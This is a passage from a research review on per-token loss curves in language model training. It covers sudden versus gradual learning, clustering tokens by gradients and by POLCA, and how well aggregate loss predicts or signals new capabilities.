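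Fitting can make a sudden drop look gradual, as well as the reverse. Chang and colleagues avoided sigmoids for individual tokens because many of their curves have several peaks and dips. They used more flexible curves, which can follow these changes but also smooth them. If the 25 pieces divide the logarithmic range from step 100 to step one million evenly, each piece covers a 1.45-fold increase in training steps. A drop that took a single step would then appear to take about 30% of the elapsed training.

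Choosing which examples to display also introduces bias. Wang and colleagues picked clear cases for their larger collection of curves from ordinary text, Chang and colleagues illustrated forgetting with tokens that had high forgetting scores, and Michaud and colleagues described their abrupt and smooth examples as extreme. Such examples are useful for showing what can happen, but even if only one token in 10,000 had a striking curve, a million trajectories would include 100 of them. A random sample would show the typical curve much better.

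### Testing the sigmoid against other shapes

To test whether tokens really have localised drops, researchers could fit several shapes to every trajectory and see which best predicts checkpoints left out of the fit. The candidates should include at least:

- a constant, for tokens that never improve
- a power law with a floor, for gradual learning
- one sigmoid, for a single drop
- two sigmoids, for several drops

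Two sigmoids will always fit the existing points at least as well as one, so the researchers should compare the fits by how well they predict left-out checkpoints. They should leave out blocks of neighbouring checkpoints, since a single missing point is easy to guess from the points on either side. They could also generate gradual curves with realistic noise and count how often the method wrongly finds a drop. They should fit all the shapes against the same measure of time, because changing the measure changes which shapes are plausible.

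The softmax result of Liu and colleagues is a theoretical reason to include the power law. It applies to the average loss, so it does not establish the shape of any single trajectory, but it suggests that a token's loss might keep falling slowly after a sudden drop. A sigmoid instead approaches its final level exponentially. A curve with a sharp drop and a power-law tail might fit better than a sigmoid or a power law alone.

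Neither Wang and colleagues nor *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports such a comparison. The OLMo-2 study found that the average follows a power law closely only when it includes enough tokens, and that the error shrinks quickly as more are added. Averaging either sudden drops or noisy gradual declines could produce this result, so it does not distinguish between them.

### Do the same drops appear in other runs?

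Michaud and colleagues warn that the abrupt drops they saw between model sizes could be noise, because they had only one run of each size. They suggest training several seeds per size and checking whether the mean loss over seeds falls smoothly. But a smooth mean wouldn't show that the drops were noise, because the loss in each seed could drop suddenly at a different model size. Averaging over seeds would then hide the drops, just as averaging over tokens does.

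The losses of separate seeds are more informative. If learning is sudden, models of an intermediate size should split into one group with a high loss on the token and another with a low loss, whereas gradual learning should give most of them intermediate losses. Baherwani and colleagues build on earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed, depending on the seed.

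Measuring probability or accuracy can make models appear to fall into two groups even when the underlying log-odds do not. Suppose the log-odds of the correct token were spread evenly between −6 and 6 across many seeds. About 32% of the models would give that token a probability below 10%, and another 32% would give it more than 90%. The losses would bunch near zero but would be spread fairly evenly from about 0.7 to 6 nats. A second cluster at high loss would therefore be better evidence of sudden learning than two clusters in probability or accuracy.

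The Pythia results are also hard to attribute to noise because, at the two largest sizes Baherwani and colleagues tested (160 and 410 million weights), all ten seeds eventually completed the repeated string of digits. A chance fluctuation would be unlikely to produce the right answer in every run and then persist. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, and the seeds that did learn it did so at very different times.

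That scatter doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Chang and colleagues, who found that a token's curve was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. That closeness depends largely on the height of the curves, not on when they drop. So does the correlation between all the predictions of two runs, which stayed above 0.95 after step 1,000.

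The age of acquisition is a better measure of timing, and it correlates at 0.84 between runs. If the typical spread in acquisition times across tokens were a factor of three, the same token's acquisition time would still typically differ between two runs by almost a factor of two, so a token learned at step 20,000 in one run could easily be learned at step 37,000 in another.

The two studies also looked at very different tokens. Chang and colleagues sampled ordinary text, while Baherwani and colleagues chose a few prompts that need particular attention patterns. If 5% of tokens had completely random learning times and the other 95% had a correlation of 0.88 between runs, the overall correlation would still be about 0.84, assuming both groups had a similar average and spread. The correlation can therefore be high even if timing is unpredictable for a minority of tokens.

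Wang and colleagues' evidence lies between the two. They ranked the 5,955 retained arithmetic examples by learning time in each of the two runs, which used different mixes of easy and hard examples. The ranks correlated at 0.87, so an example's rank typically differed by about 880 places between runs. The differences were larger among examples learned late. They also report that the same token in ordinary text was learned at similar times in three runs.

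The theory of plateaus would predict a broad order with random variation within it. Common words and short phrases give a strong signal in every run, so the order in which they are learned depends little on the seed. When the signal is weak, small differences in the starting weights can greatly change how long the plateau lasts. In the task with odd and even sums, the output bits are about equally hard to learn, and Baherwani and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds learned them in different orders and at different times. Induction heads are an exception among attention patterns because their starting times vary little between seeds.

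A drop can therefore be real without happening at the same step in every run. To check one, researchers can align the runs at the step where each learns the token, then compare the height of the plateau and the size and width of the drop. Averaging the runs by training step instead would spread the drop over the range of learning times and make it look gradual.

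## How can tokens that improve for the same reason be found?

Tokens that depend on the same ability should benefit from the same changes to the weights, so researchers can look for such tokens by comparing gradients instead of loss curves. Gradient methods find groups of tokens that share a recognisable pattern, such as the next number in a list or a digit that needs a carry. There is much less evidence that the losses in such a group drop together.

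### Why similar loss curves are not enough

The obvious method is to group tokens whose losses fall at the same time. *SmallToLarge (S2L)* (2024) groups training examples by their loss curves to choose data for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task. Examples with similar curves on a 70-million-weight Pythia model also had similar curves on one with 2.8 billion weights. The paper also gives a theorem that examples with similar loss curves have similar gradients.

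The losses on two tokens can fall at the same time for unrelated reasons. In Pythia, induction heads appear while verb agreement is still improving, so the losses on a repeated name and on a plural verb could drop together. Clustering by loss curve would then put both tokens in one group.

Polygenic tokens, which need more than one ability, can make clustering find more groups than there are abilities. Suppose that some tokens need only ability A, which the model learns at step 10,000, others need only ability B, which it learns at step 50,000, and the rest need both. Their loss curves have three shapes, so clustering finds three groups for two abilities. Ten abilities could produce up to 1,023 combinations.

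### Clustering tokens by gradient

The gradient for one token is a list with one number per weight, showing how a small increase in that weight would change the token's loss. If two tokens have gradients that point the same way, any small update that helps one also helps the other. Michaud and colleagues used this to look for quanta in the smallest Pythia model:

1. They picked 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, and they expected well-predicted tokens to be more likely to depend on a single quantum.
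2. In choosing these, they left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and early trials had trouble grouping them.
3. They computed each token's gradient for the weights in the attention and feedforward layers. They omitted the embedding and output weights, which may reveal more about the tokens going in and out than about the computation in between.
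4. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and converted it to a similarity, 1 − angle/180°. This is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
5. They grouped the tokens with spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and separates the parts with weak links between them. The user chooses the number of clusters, which was 400 for the published examples.

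Many of the clusters made sense, though not all. In most of them the model was predicting one particular token, usually in one kind of context. A more abstract cluster contained the next number in numbered sequences, so the correct token varied within the cluster. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster was "time" after "Once upon a", and another was the comma after opening phrases such as "One day".

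Nobody knows the true groups in ordinary text, but *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested gradient clustering on data with known groups. The training examples came from several teacher models, and clustering grouped them by teacher with an F1 score of 98.7%. This is encouraging, but distinguishing teachers may be easier than distinguishing the reasons for predicting a token.

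Michaud and colleagues put each token in exactly one cluster, which they admit is probably unrealistic. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) avoids this by expressing each document's gradient as a sum of a few shared components, so one document can belong to several groups. The same approach could in principle work for tokens.

Gradients also change during training. *ClusterUCB* (2025) grouped fine-tuning examples by their gradients at the start of training and found that, on most benchmarks, the groups became less useful as training went on. Clusters from a single checkpoint therefore reflect only the gradients at that checkpoint and do not show when the model learned anything.

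Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and measure how the loss on each token varies with changes in each attention head. They then cluster tokens that have similar patterns across the heads. From 780,000 tokens in context, they found 510 clusters in a Pythia model with 14 million weights, including exponents in mathematics and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate tool for breaking down a model's internal activity. This suggests that many of the clusters are real, but this evidence too comes from a finished model.

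### Do the cluster sizes fit the theory?

In the quantization model, the frequency of the kth most common quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1). Michaud and colleagues measured α as 0.083 from the losses of different Pythia models. If each cluster is one quantum, a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08.

They repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters, drew a line along the outer edge of the curves, and measured its slope as −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory.

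This is weak support, though. A cluster can only have rank 1,000 if there are at least 1,000 clusters, so the clusters average ten tokens or fewer. The method also did poorly on the artificial odd-or-even problem, where the researchers knew the true slope was −1.4 but measured about −1.1. If the same bias applied to language, the true slope would be near −1.5, further from the prediction.

A simpler possible explanation for a slope in this range is that cluster sizes largely reflect how common different words are. Most clusters contain a single predicted token, and word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which has a slope of −1. The measurement is too imprecise to distinguish −1 from −1.08.

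### Splitting a token's loss by direction

Researchers need to follow the training run to find out when the model learned what a group of tokens has in common. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced loss change allocation in *LCA*. The method divides each change in loss among the weights, and a weight's share is its gradient multiplied by the change in its value. For small enough steps, the shares add up to the total change in loss. Lan and colleagues kept the accumulated error below 1% by computing gradients at extra points within each training step. In their image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of the weights were lowering the loss at a typical step.

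Kangaslahti and colleagues adapted this into POLCA, short for projection-oriented loss change allocation. It works on single tokens, and it divides the change among directions instead of weights. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights at once. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2024), in *Loss in the Crowd*, first tried the method on arithmetic, and their later paper adds English text. The algorithm has five steps:

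1. **Choose directions.** At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, and add it to the list. Each new direction must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. (In mathematical terms, it is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, after removing the earlier directions.)
2. **Divide up the changes.** Between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, estimate how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token.
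3. **Add them up.** The running total for one token and one direction is its projected loss. It starts at zero and falls when movement along that direction helps the token.
4. **Filter.** Discard directions along which the mean projected loss rises over the run. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose projected loss rises.
5. **Cluster.** Group the remaining curves separately for each direction, so that one token can belong to several groups. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups and leaves out tokens that fit none of them.

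The estimate in the second step is

change = g·m + ½·h·m²

Here m is how far the weights moved along the direction, g is the slope of the token's loss in that direction at the first checkpoint, and h is the curvature of the token's loss in that direction. The second term corrects for the slope changing along the way. Computing h separately for every token would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature of the average loss:

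h for the token ≈ h for the average × (change in the token's slope) / (change in the average slope)

If this estimate is accurate, the formula amounts to multiplying the movement by the mean of the token's slopes at the two checkpoints.

Suppose that the weights move 0.2 along direction 1 and 0.1 along direction 2. Token A has a slope of −2.5 and a curvature of 5 along direction 1, and a slope of −0.1 and a curvature of 2 along direction 2. The two changes are

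direction 1: −2.5 × 0.2 + ½ × 5 × 0.2² = −0.4

direction 2: −0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0

So all of the improvement comes from direction 1. The table extends this invented example with a token B, which benefits from the two directions in the opposite order.

| Checkpoint | A, direction 1 | A, direction 2 | B, direction 1 | B, direction 2 | Actual loss on either token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
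| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

Clustering by loss curve cannot separate the tokens because their actual losses are identical, but clustering by projected loss can. The example also shows that similar loss curves do not guarantee similar gradients without further assumptions, since A and B start with nearly perpendicular gradients.

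### Finding the tokens that need a carry

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the model has to carry a 1 into the tens place and another into the thousands place. They used 50 directions to follow 5,000 output digits over 10,000 training steps, and checked whether any cluster consisted mainly of digits that receive a carry.

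With POLCA, 97.3% of the tokens in the purest such cluster were digits that receive a carry, compared with 51.4% with ordinary loss curves. If the numbers are random, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so clustering by ordinary loss curves did little better than chance at isolating carries, though it largely separated the digits by position.

The researchers also counted clusters with a late transition, meaning that the average break point comes after step 1,000, when the mean loss levels off. Late transitions appeared in 35.5% of POLCA's clusters and in none of the clusters made from ordinary loss curves. The table includes the variations they tried, and its third column shows the share of carries that the purest cluster captured, excluding outliers.

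| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Share of carries captured | Clusters with a late transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 51.4% | 77% | 0% |
| Change in actual loss | 52.4% | 96% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, 50 largest weights | 79.2% | 77% | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along POLCA's directions | 66.4% | 95% | 28.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 94.8% | 77% | 30.7% |
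| POLCA | 97.3% | 74% | 35.5% |
| POLCA, checkpoints shuffled when choosing directions | 85.6% | 70% | 30.4% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90.2% | 66% | 3.1% |

The comparison with POLCA is somewhat unfair to ordinary loss curves. Clustering those curves gave only two clusters, so the share of clusters with a late transition could only have been 0%, 50% or 100%. POLCA clusters the tokens again for each direction, which gives it many more chances to produce a pure cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this task.

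Extra chances alone cannot explain the purity, because every cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens, and a random group of that size would almost never be 90% carries. Splitting the loss by direction does seem to reveal which digits need a carry. But random directions do this nearly as well, so the sharply curved directions are not essential for finding the group.

The choice of directions matters much more for the late transitions, which fall from 35.5% to 3.1% with random directions. However, the break-point formula returns a time for any curve. For pure noise, these times would average about 5,000 in a 10,000-step run, so a cluster of purely noisy curves would count as having a late transition. Random directions rarely produced late transitions, so noise does not have this effect in every direction, but sharply curved directions could be noisier. The squared slope also gives 28.4%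 late transitions, although it measures how sensitive a token's loss is to a direction, not whether the loss improved. Some of the late transitions may therefore reflect noise or changes in sensitivity.

### Grammatical patterns in Wikipedia

For the English test, the researchers trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on about 115 million tokens of Wikipedia. They tracked the loss on 12,600 tokens, with a checkpoint every 200 steps. They started with 30 directions and discarded four because the mean projected loss rose along them.

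To label the clusters, the researchers used software to tag the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. A cluster got a simple label if one or two tags at some position covered at least 70% of its tokens. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one such cluster. They then refined the labels by hand, using each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples closest to its centre.

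Several clusters matched grammatical constructions. One contained commas after a parenthetical phrase. Another contained words in phrases that rename a noun, as in "Lima, the capital of Peru". A third cluster, along the same direction as the second, contained similar phrases that do not rename anything, such as items in a list. Its projected loss tended to rise when the second cluster's fell. The two patterns may be competing, and the model may first have to learn to tell them apart.

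Some projected losses changed abruptly while the average actual loss of the same tokens fell smoothly. But in the published examples, projected losses fell by only about 0.1 to 1 nat, while actual losses fell from around 10 nats. Even an abrupt change of 0.1 nats would be hard to see in a token's actual loss.

Clusters of ordinary loss curves showed transitions only very early in training. There were again only two clusters. One consisted of padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length, and the other contained later pieces of nouns. Individual tokens may still have had late transitions, because each cluster's curve is a broad average.

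On average, the filtering removed 6,656 of the 12,600 tokens for each direction, so a typical direction made slightly more tokens worse than better. Kangaslahti and colleagues infer from this that any one direction is irrelevant to many tokens. But discarding every curve that ends higher than it started leaves only curves that fall, even if they are drifting at random. The filtering doesn't ensure that the falls are abrupt or that the clusters make grammatical sense.

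### What a drop along one direction means

A token's projected loss can drop suddenly when its actual loss does not. If movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.5 nats while movement along others raises it by 0.5, the model's prediction has not improved. In one of the arithmetic plots, projected loss seems to fall by about 4 nats for some tokens whose actual loss never reached 4 nats. Either movement along other directions raised the loss, or the estimates were inaccurate.

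Kangaslahti and colleagues intend the two kinds of loss to differ. A polygenic token can improve for several reasons, and a direction could isolate one of them. This requires movement along a direction to correspond to learning a particular skill. They acknowledge that a skill might not stay tied to one direction throughout training and that one direction might mix several skills. To support the assumption, they cite evidence that models whose weights lie on a straight line between those of two similar trained models tend to keep, and even improve on, the abilities of both.

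The choice of sharply curved directions is harder to defend. It draws on *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018), which reports that gradients soon lie almost entirely within a few such directions. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested whether learning happens along these directions. They trained small image and text classifiers until the gradients lined up with the sharpest directions, then kept only the part of each update along those directions, and the loss stopped falling. When they removed that part instead, training worked as well as before.

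Their explanation is that random batches make the weights bounce from side to side in a steep valley while progress happens along its floor. They illustrate this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely along x, but most of the loss, 0.125 out of 0.175, comes from y.

This result does not apply directly to POLCA, because Song and colleagues recomputed the sharpest directions at every step, while POLCA collects them from the whole run. Training may later make slow, steady progress along a direction that was sharp at step 200. Kangaslahti and colleagues discuss the problem and rely on the filter to remove directions that only oscillate. But if the weights only oscillated along a direction, the mean projected loss would be about as likely to end slightly below zero as above it, so the filter might keep around half of such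 directions.

The accuracy of the estimates is also uncertain. Lan and colleagues needed extra gradients within a single training step, whereas POLCA makes one estimate for every 20 steps in the arithmetic test and every 200 in the English one. The low learning rate helps limit the error. In the arithmetic test, the curves with and without the curvature term were almost identical, but this compares two estimates with each other, not with the actual change in loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report how much of the actual change their directions account for, whereas Lan and colleagues could check their total against it because they included every weight.

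An intervention would be more convincing. Researchers could take the finished arithmetic model, undo its movement along the direction that picks out carries, and test whether its performance falls more on sums with a carry than on other sums. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) supports a related claim with this kind of evidence. Its models learned intermediate steps of an algorithm before the task loss fell, and removing individual steps harmed performance. Important learning can therefore happen without a drop in loss, which makes POLCA's premise plausible but does not confirm the particular transitions found with POLCA.

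POLCA would take much more computing power on larger models, because it needs both the sharpest directions and frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that directions that are easier to compute would work almost as well. Their results support this for finding groups of tokens, but not for finding late transitions, which almost disappeared when they used random directions.

Michaud and colleagues clustered tokens using a finished Pythia model, but Pythia's earlier checkpoints are public. A simpler test would be to plot the loss on every token in a cluster across those checkpoints and see whether the drops coincide more closely than they do for equally common tokens from other clusters.

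## Can a change in capability be detected from the aggregate loss?

The shape of the aggregate loss curve shows a change in capability only if the change is large or very abrupt. The level of the curve is more useful, because researchers who know how earlier models scored at each level of loss can roughly predict how a similar model will score. To find out when a model learns a particular skill, they usually need a more specific measurement.

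### A small drop in a falling average

Suppose that a new ability lowers the loss by 3 nats on 0.1% of tokens. By the share-times-size rule, the average falls by 0.003 nats. But the average is falling anyway. Suppose that 1 nat of it is reducible, meaning that more training could eventually remove it, and that this part shrinks in proportion to t^−0.1. Training for 10% longer then lowers the average by

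1 − 1.1^−0.1 ≈ 0.0095 nats

This ordinary decline is about three times as large as the drop.

Noise is the smaller problem if the test text is fixed and large. Suppose the text has ten million tokens, and the change in loss on a single token between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1 nat. If the changes are independent across tokens, the standard error of the mean change is about 0.0003 nats, a tenth of the drop. The last few training batches also push the average loss up or down a little, but averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces this effect.

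It is harder to know how far the average loss would have fallen without the new ability. A total fall of 0.0125 nats could come from the ordinary decline plus the new ability, or from a faster ordinary decline, with an exponent of 0.132 instead of 0.1, and no new ability.

General formulas for the loss are not accurate enough to reveal a drop this small. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits the loss of models with 14 to 600 million weights as a constant, plus a term for model size, plus 16,597/D^0.435, where D is the number of training tokens. If that loss is in nats, 10% more data at 10 billion tokens lowers it by about 0.03 nats, ten times the drop. The formula's typical error is about 4% of the loss, which for a loss of 3 nats is 0.13 nats, more than 40 times the drop. Extrapolating from a run's own recent losses would be more accurate, but changes to the learning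 rate or the data mix also change the curve's shape.

The speed of the drop matters as well as its size, as in the earlier example with 2% of tokens. The table uses the same drop of 0.003 nats and the same assumptions about the ordinary decline.

| Extra training during the drop | Ordinary decline, in nats | Drop ÷ ordinary decline |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0670 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.0095 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.0010 | 3 |
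| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 30 |

If all the affected tokens improved within 1% more training, the average would briefly fall four times as fast as usual, and closely spaced checkpoints could show this. But Baherwani and colleagues found with copying that tokens that need the same ability do not always improve together. A step in the average also would not show which ability caused it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that most transitions are too small to appear in the slope of the loss, so a smooth slope is not evidence that nothing changed.

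### What the level of the loss predicts

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested each model on 12 benchmarks, including trivia, reading comprehension, school and professional exams, and mathematics. On each benchmark, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger model that had reached the same loss sooner. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion weights, gave similar results.

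On 10 of the 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.94 or stronger. Loss and scores both improve over a training run, so this correlation alone would not be surprising. The overlap between models of different sizes is better evidence that the loss level carries information about capability.

On four of the benchmarks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These were two broad exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math problems. On the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct choice, which showed the same flat stretch. The probability scale probably did not cause the flat stretch, because guessing among four choices gives 25%, and at that level even a small steady gain in log-odds would raise the probability noticeably.

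The loss curve need not change visibly at a loss of 2.2. That value is useful only because earlier models had already passed it. Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, and they point out that extrapolating from the higher-loss models would not predict it.

Even a reliable loss threshold only roughly predicts when an ability will appear, because the loss falls so slowly late in training. Under the assumptions of the opening calculation, lowering the loss by 0.05 nats takes 67% more training. An error of 0.05 nats in the threshold could therefore lead researchers to expect the ability far too early or too late.

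Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what the relationship depends on, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and fitted

task loss − E₁ ≈ K × (general loss − E₂)^κ

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted this curve substantially, while changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba made only a slight difference.

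A curve that predicts task loss well does not always predict what the model can do. Mamba's loss on the correct answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, followed the fitted curve, but the model's accuracy stayed at chance, presumably because the wrong answers were becoming more likely too.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the term perplexity-capability correspondence for the general pattern that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if nobody could have listed those capabilities in advance. They assume this to compare designs for small models by loss alone. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* supports the assumption when the training data differs slightly. Some of its models were trained on repeated text and others also on paraphrases of that text, but their average benchmark scores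 still fell on one curve against validation loss. Averaging could hide differences on individual benchmarks, though.

### Where the prediction fails

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, jumped or showed no trend.

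The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. With one validation set, models trained on two web collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With a validation set of code, one collection seemed much better. On another task, changing the validation set reversed which collection seemed better.

This disagrees with Du and colleagues less than it seems. In the 39% figure, "predictable" means that the score is close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task that jumps at a particular loss fails that test, but its score could still depend only on the loss. A researcher with models on both sides of the jump could predict the score of a new model in between, but could not predict the jump from models that have not reached it. Du and colleagues mostly show that the loss is good for interpolation, while the sceptical study shows that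 it is often bad for extrapolation. Tasks with noisy scores or no trend are a problem for both uses, although in at least one case the trend was missing because the models compared had too narrow a range of losses.

Lower loss does not always mean better performance, even among models with similar training data. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a transformer with 64 wide layers to one with 256 narrow layers. The wide model had a significantly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on benchmarks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested models on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results, but in three of the five groups of models, some with a lower loss did worse. The loss is therefore a reasonable first estimate of capability for a model much like its predecessors, before fine-tuning, but a poor basis for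 ruling out a particular ability.

### A skill that got worse while the loss fell

The forced-choice task in *Copying Before Suppression* tests a capability that can change without a noticeable change in the average loss. The model reads an unfinished sentence like "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the menu to" and has to prefer "Mary", which occurs once, over "John", which occurs twice.

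Pythia's 160-million-parameter model initially preferred the right name in about 50% of prompts, which is chance. That share fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and recovered soon afterwards. Meanwhile, the model's mean loss on ordinary text fell at every checkpoint measured, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. All nine additional runs, which varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights, also dipped below chance, and their lowest points averaged 27.7%. New names and sentence templates gave a similar result.

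This seems to have happened because one part of the skill developed before another. At step 2,000, a group of attention heads was already raising the probability of the repeated name, while the head that would later lower it the most gave the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention. When the researchers replaced the harmful heads' output with an average from prompts without a repeated name, the preference for the right name improved in all four models. In three models, they also copied the later head's finished weights into the early checkpoint, which recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement reached by the end of training.

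This dip could be hidden even in a per-token loss. At step 2,000, the model gave the repeated name, "John", an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name, "Mary", 1.2%. Both are far above the roughly 0.002% an untrained model would give. The loss on "Mary" had therefore fallen a long way since the start of training, even though the model had learned to prefer "John".

The change was almost impossible to detect in the average loss. The gap between the two names is about 0.7 nats. If one token in 10,000 depended on such a choice, raising the correct name's probability to that of the repeated name would lower the mean loss by 0.00007 nats. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the mean loss fell by about 15,000 times that amount.

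### How much warning the loss gives

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the loss can signal the emergence of a capability. The 30 two-layer transformers in the experiment differed only in their seed and learned an artificial language with frequent repetition. Each developed induction heads between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe dated the heads to the point when copying lowered the loss on repeated text by at least 2 nats.

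One alarm went off when the training loss fell below 2.077, a threshold Howe chose with hindsight to make the loss alarm work as well as possible. The other went off when a previous-token head, the earlier part of the induction circuit, reached a set strength. For both alarms, the order in which they went off across runs almost perfectly matched the order in which induction appeared, with a correlation of 0.977. But the loss alarm went off a median of only 50 steps before induction appeared, and in at least one run it went off afterward. The head alarm went off a median of 975 steps before.

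The loss ranks the runs well because it mostly reflects the change as it happens. The change was also easy to detect in this setting, because repetition was so common in the artificial language that copying must have accounted for a large share of the loss. An ability that matters for one token in 1,000 would have much less effect on the average loss.

An alarm is useful only if it rarely goes off when the ability does not develop. Howe therefore trained 15 models that could not learn induction, ten on text without repetition and five with only one layer. The previous-token alarm never went off in these models. But in this language, a previous-token head was useful only for copying, so training did not favor forming one in a model that could not learn to copy.

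Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. In ten runs where induction could not develop, the previous-token head formed anyway and triggered a false alarm every time. Howe solved the problem with a combined alarm that required both a previous-token head and a small early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint.

| Alarm | Language | Correlation with the order of events | Median warning, in steps | False alarms |
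|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Simple | 0.977 | 50 | – |
| Previous-token head | Simple | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Previous-token head | Trap | – | – | 10 of 10 |
| Head and early copying together | Trap | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |

Howe also fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new runs. The rule was that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token alarm. The forecast was correct for all ten runs of a wider model on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten runs on a different simple language.

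Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between the alarm and induction. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule worked better than a fixed delay, with induction typically coming at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. A range based on this rule then covered all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before.

This evidence is unusually careful because most of the rules were fixed before the runs that tested them. But it concerns one ability in very small models, and researchers already knew which head to watch. In public Pythia models, the previous-token head also appeared before induction. At about 1 billion tokens, the head was clearly present but copying still gave almost no benefit. Induction had formed by the next checkpoint, at about 2 billion. We can't tell from Pythia how precise a forecast would be, because the change falls between two checkpoints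 in every model Howe examined.

### Watching a fixed group of tokens

The simplest alternative to the aggregate loss is the average loss over a group of tokens whose prediction depends on the ability. If the loss on every token in the group drops by 3 nats, the group's average also falls by 3 nats, while the aggregate loss falls by only 0.003. With 2,000 tokens and unrelated changes of about 1 nat per token, the standard error of the group's average would be about 0.02 nats. Even if only a tenth of the group depended on the ability, the average would fall by 0.3 nats, which would be easy to see.

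Benchmarks can supply such groups. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaces accuracy with the loss on the correct answers, measured in bits per byte. It compares the two measures by signal-to-noise ratio, which is roughly the difference between models divided by the random fluctuation within one model's training. The switch to loss raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on mathematics problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on short programming tasks. Small models get almost none of these problems right, so their accuracy stays near zero even as they improve.

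*SuperValid* (2026) builds a separate validation set for each broad domain of ability, then fits a sigmoid that predicts the domain's benchmark score from the loss on that set. This applies the approach of Du and colleagues to one average per domain instead of one average over all text. An average over a broad domain can still hide a change in a narrow skill, just as the full average can.

Measuring a fixed group takes little compute, only one pass over a short text at each checkpoint. Most of the effort goes into writing or finding suitable examples. A fixed group misses any ability that nobody thought to include. It can also mislead when the model has to choose between answers, as the dip on "Mary" and "John" shows, so it helps to record the loss on the likely wrong answer as well. A skill that takes many steps may not show in the loss on an answer someone else has written out, because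 the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

Researchers can instead measure the text a model writes. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They counted the correct and incorrect words in its output and found a shift that did not appear in the loss curves. This is weak evidence of a sudden change, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. Scoring words this way has the same threshold effect as scoring only complete answers.

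### Watching the model's internals

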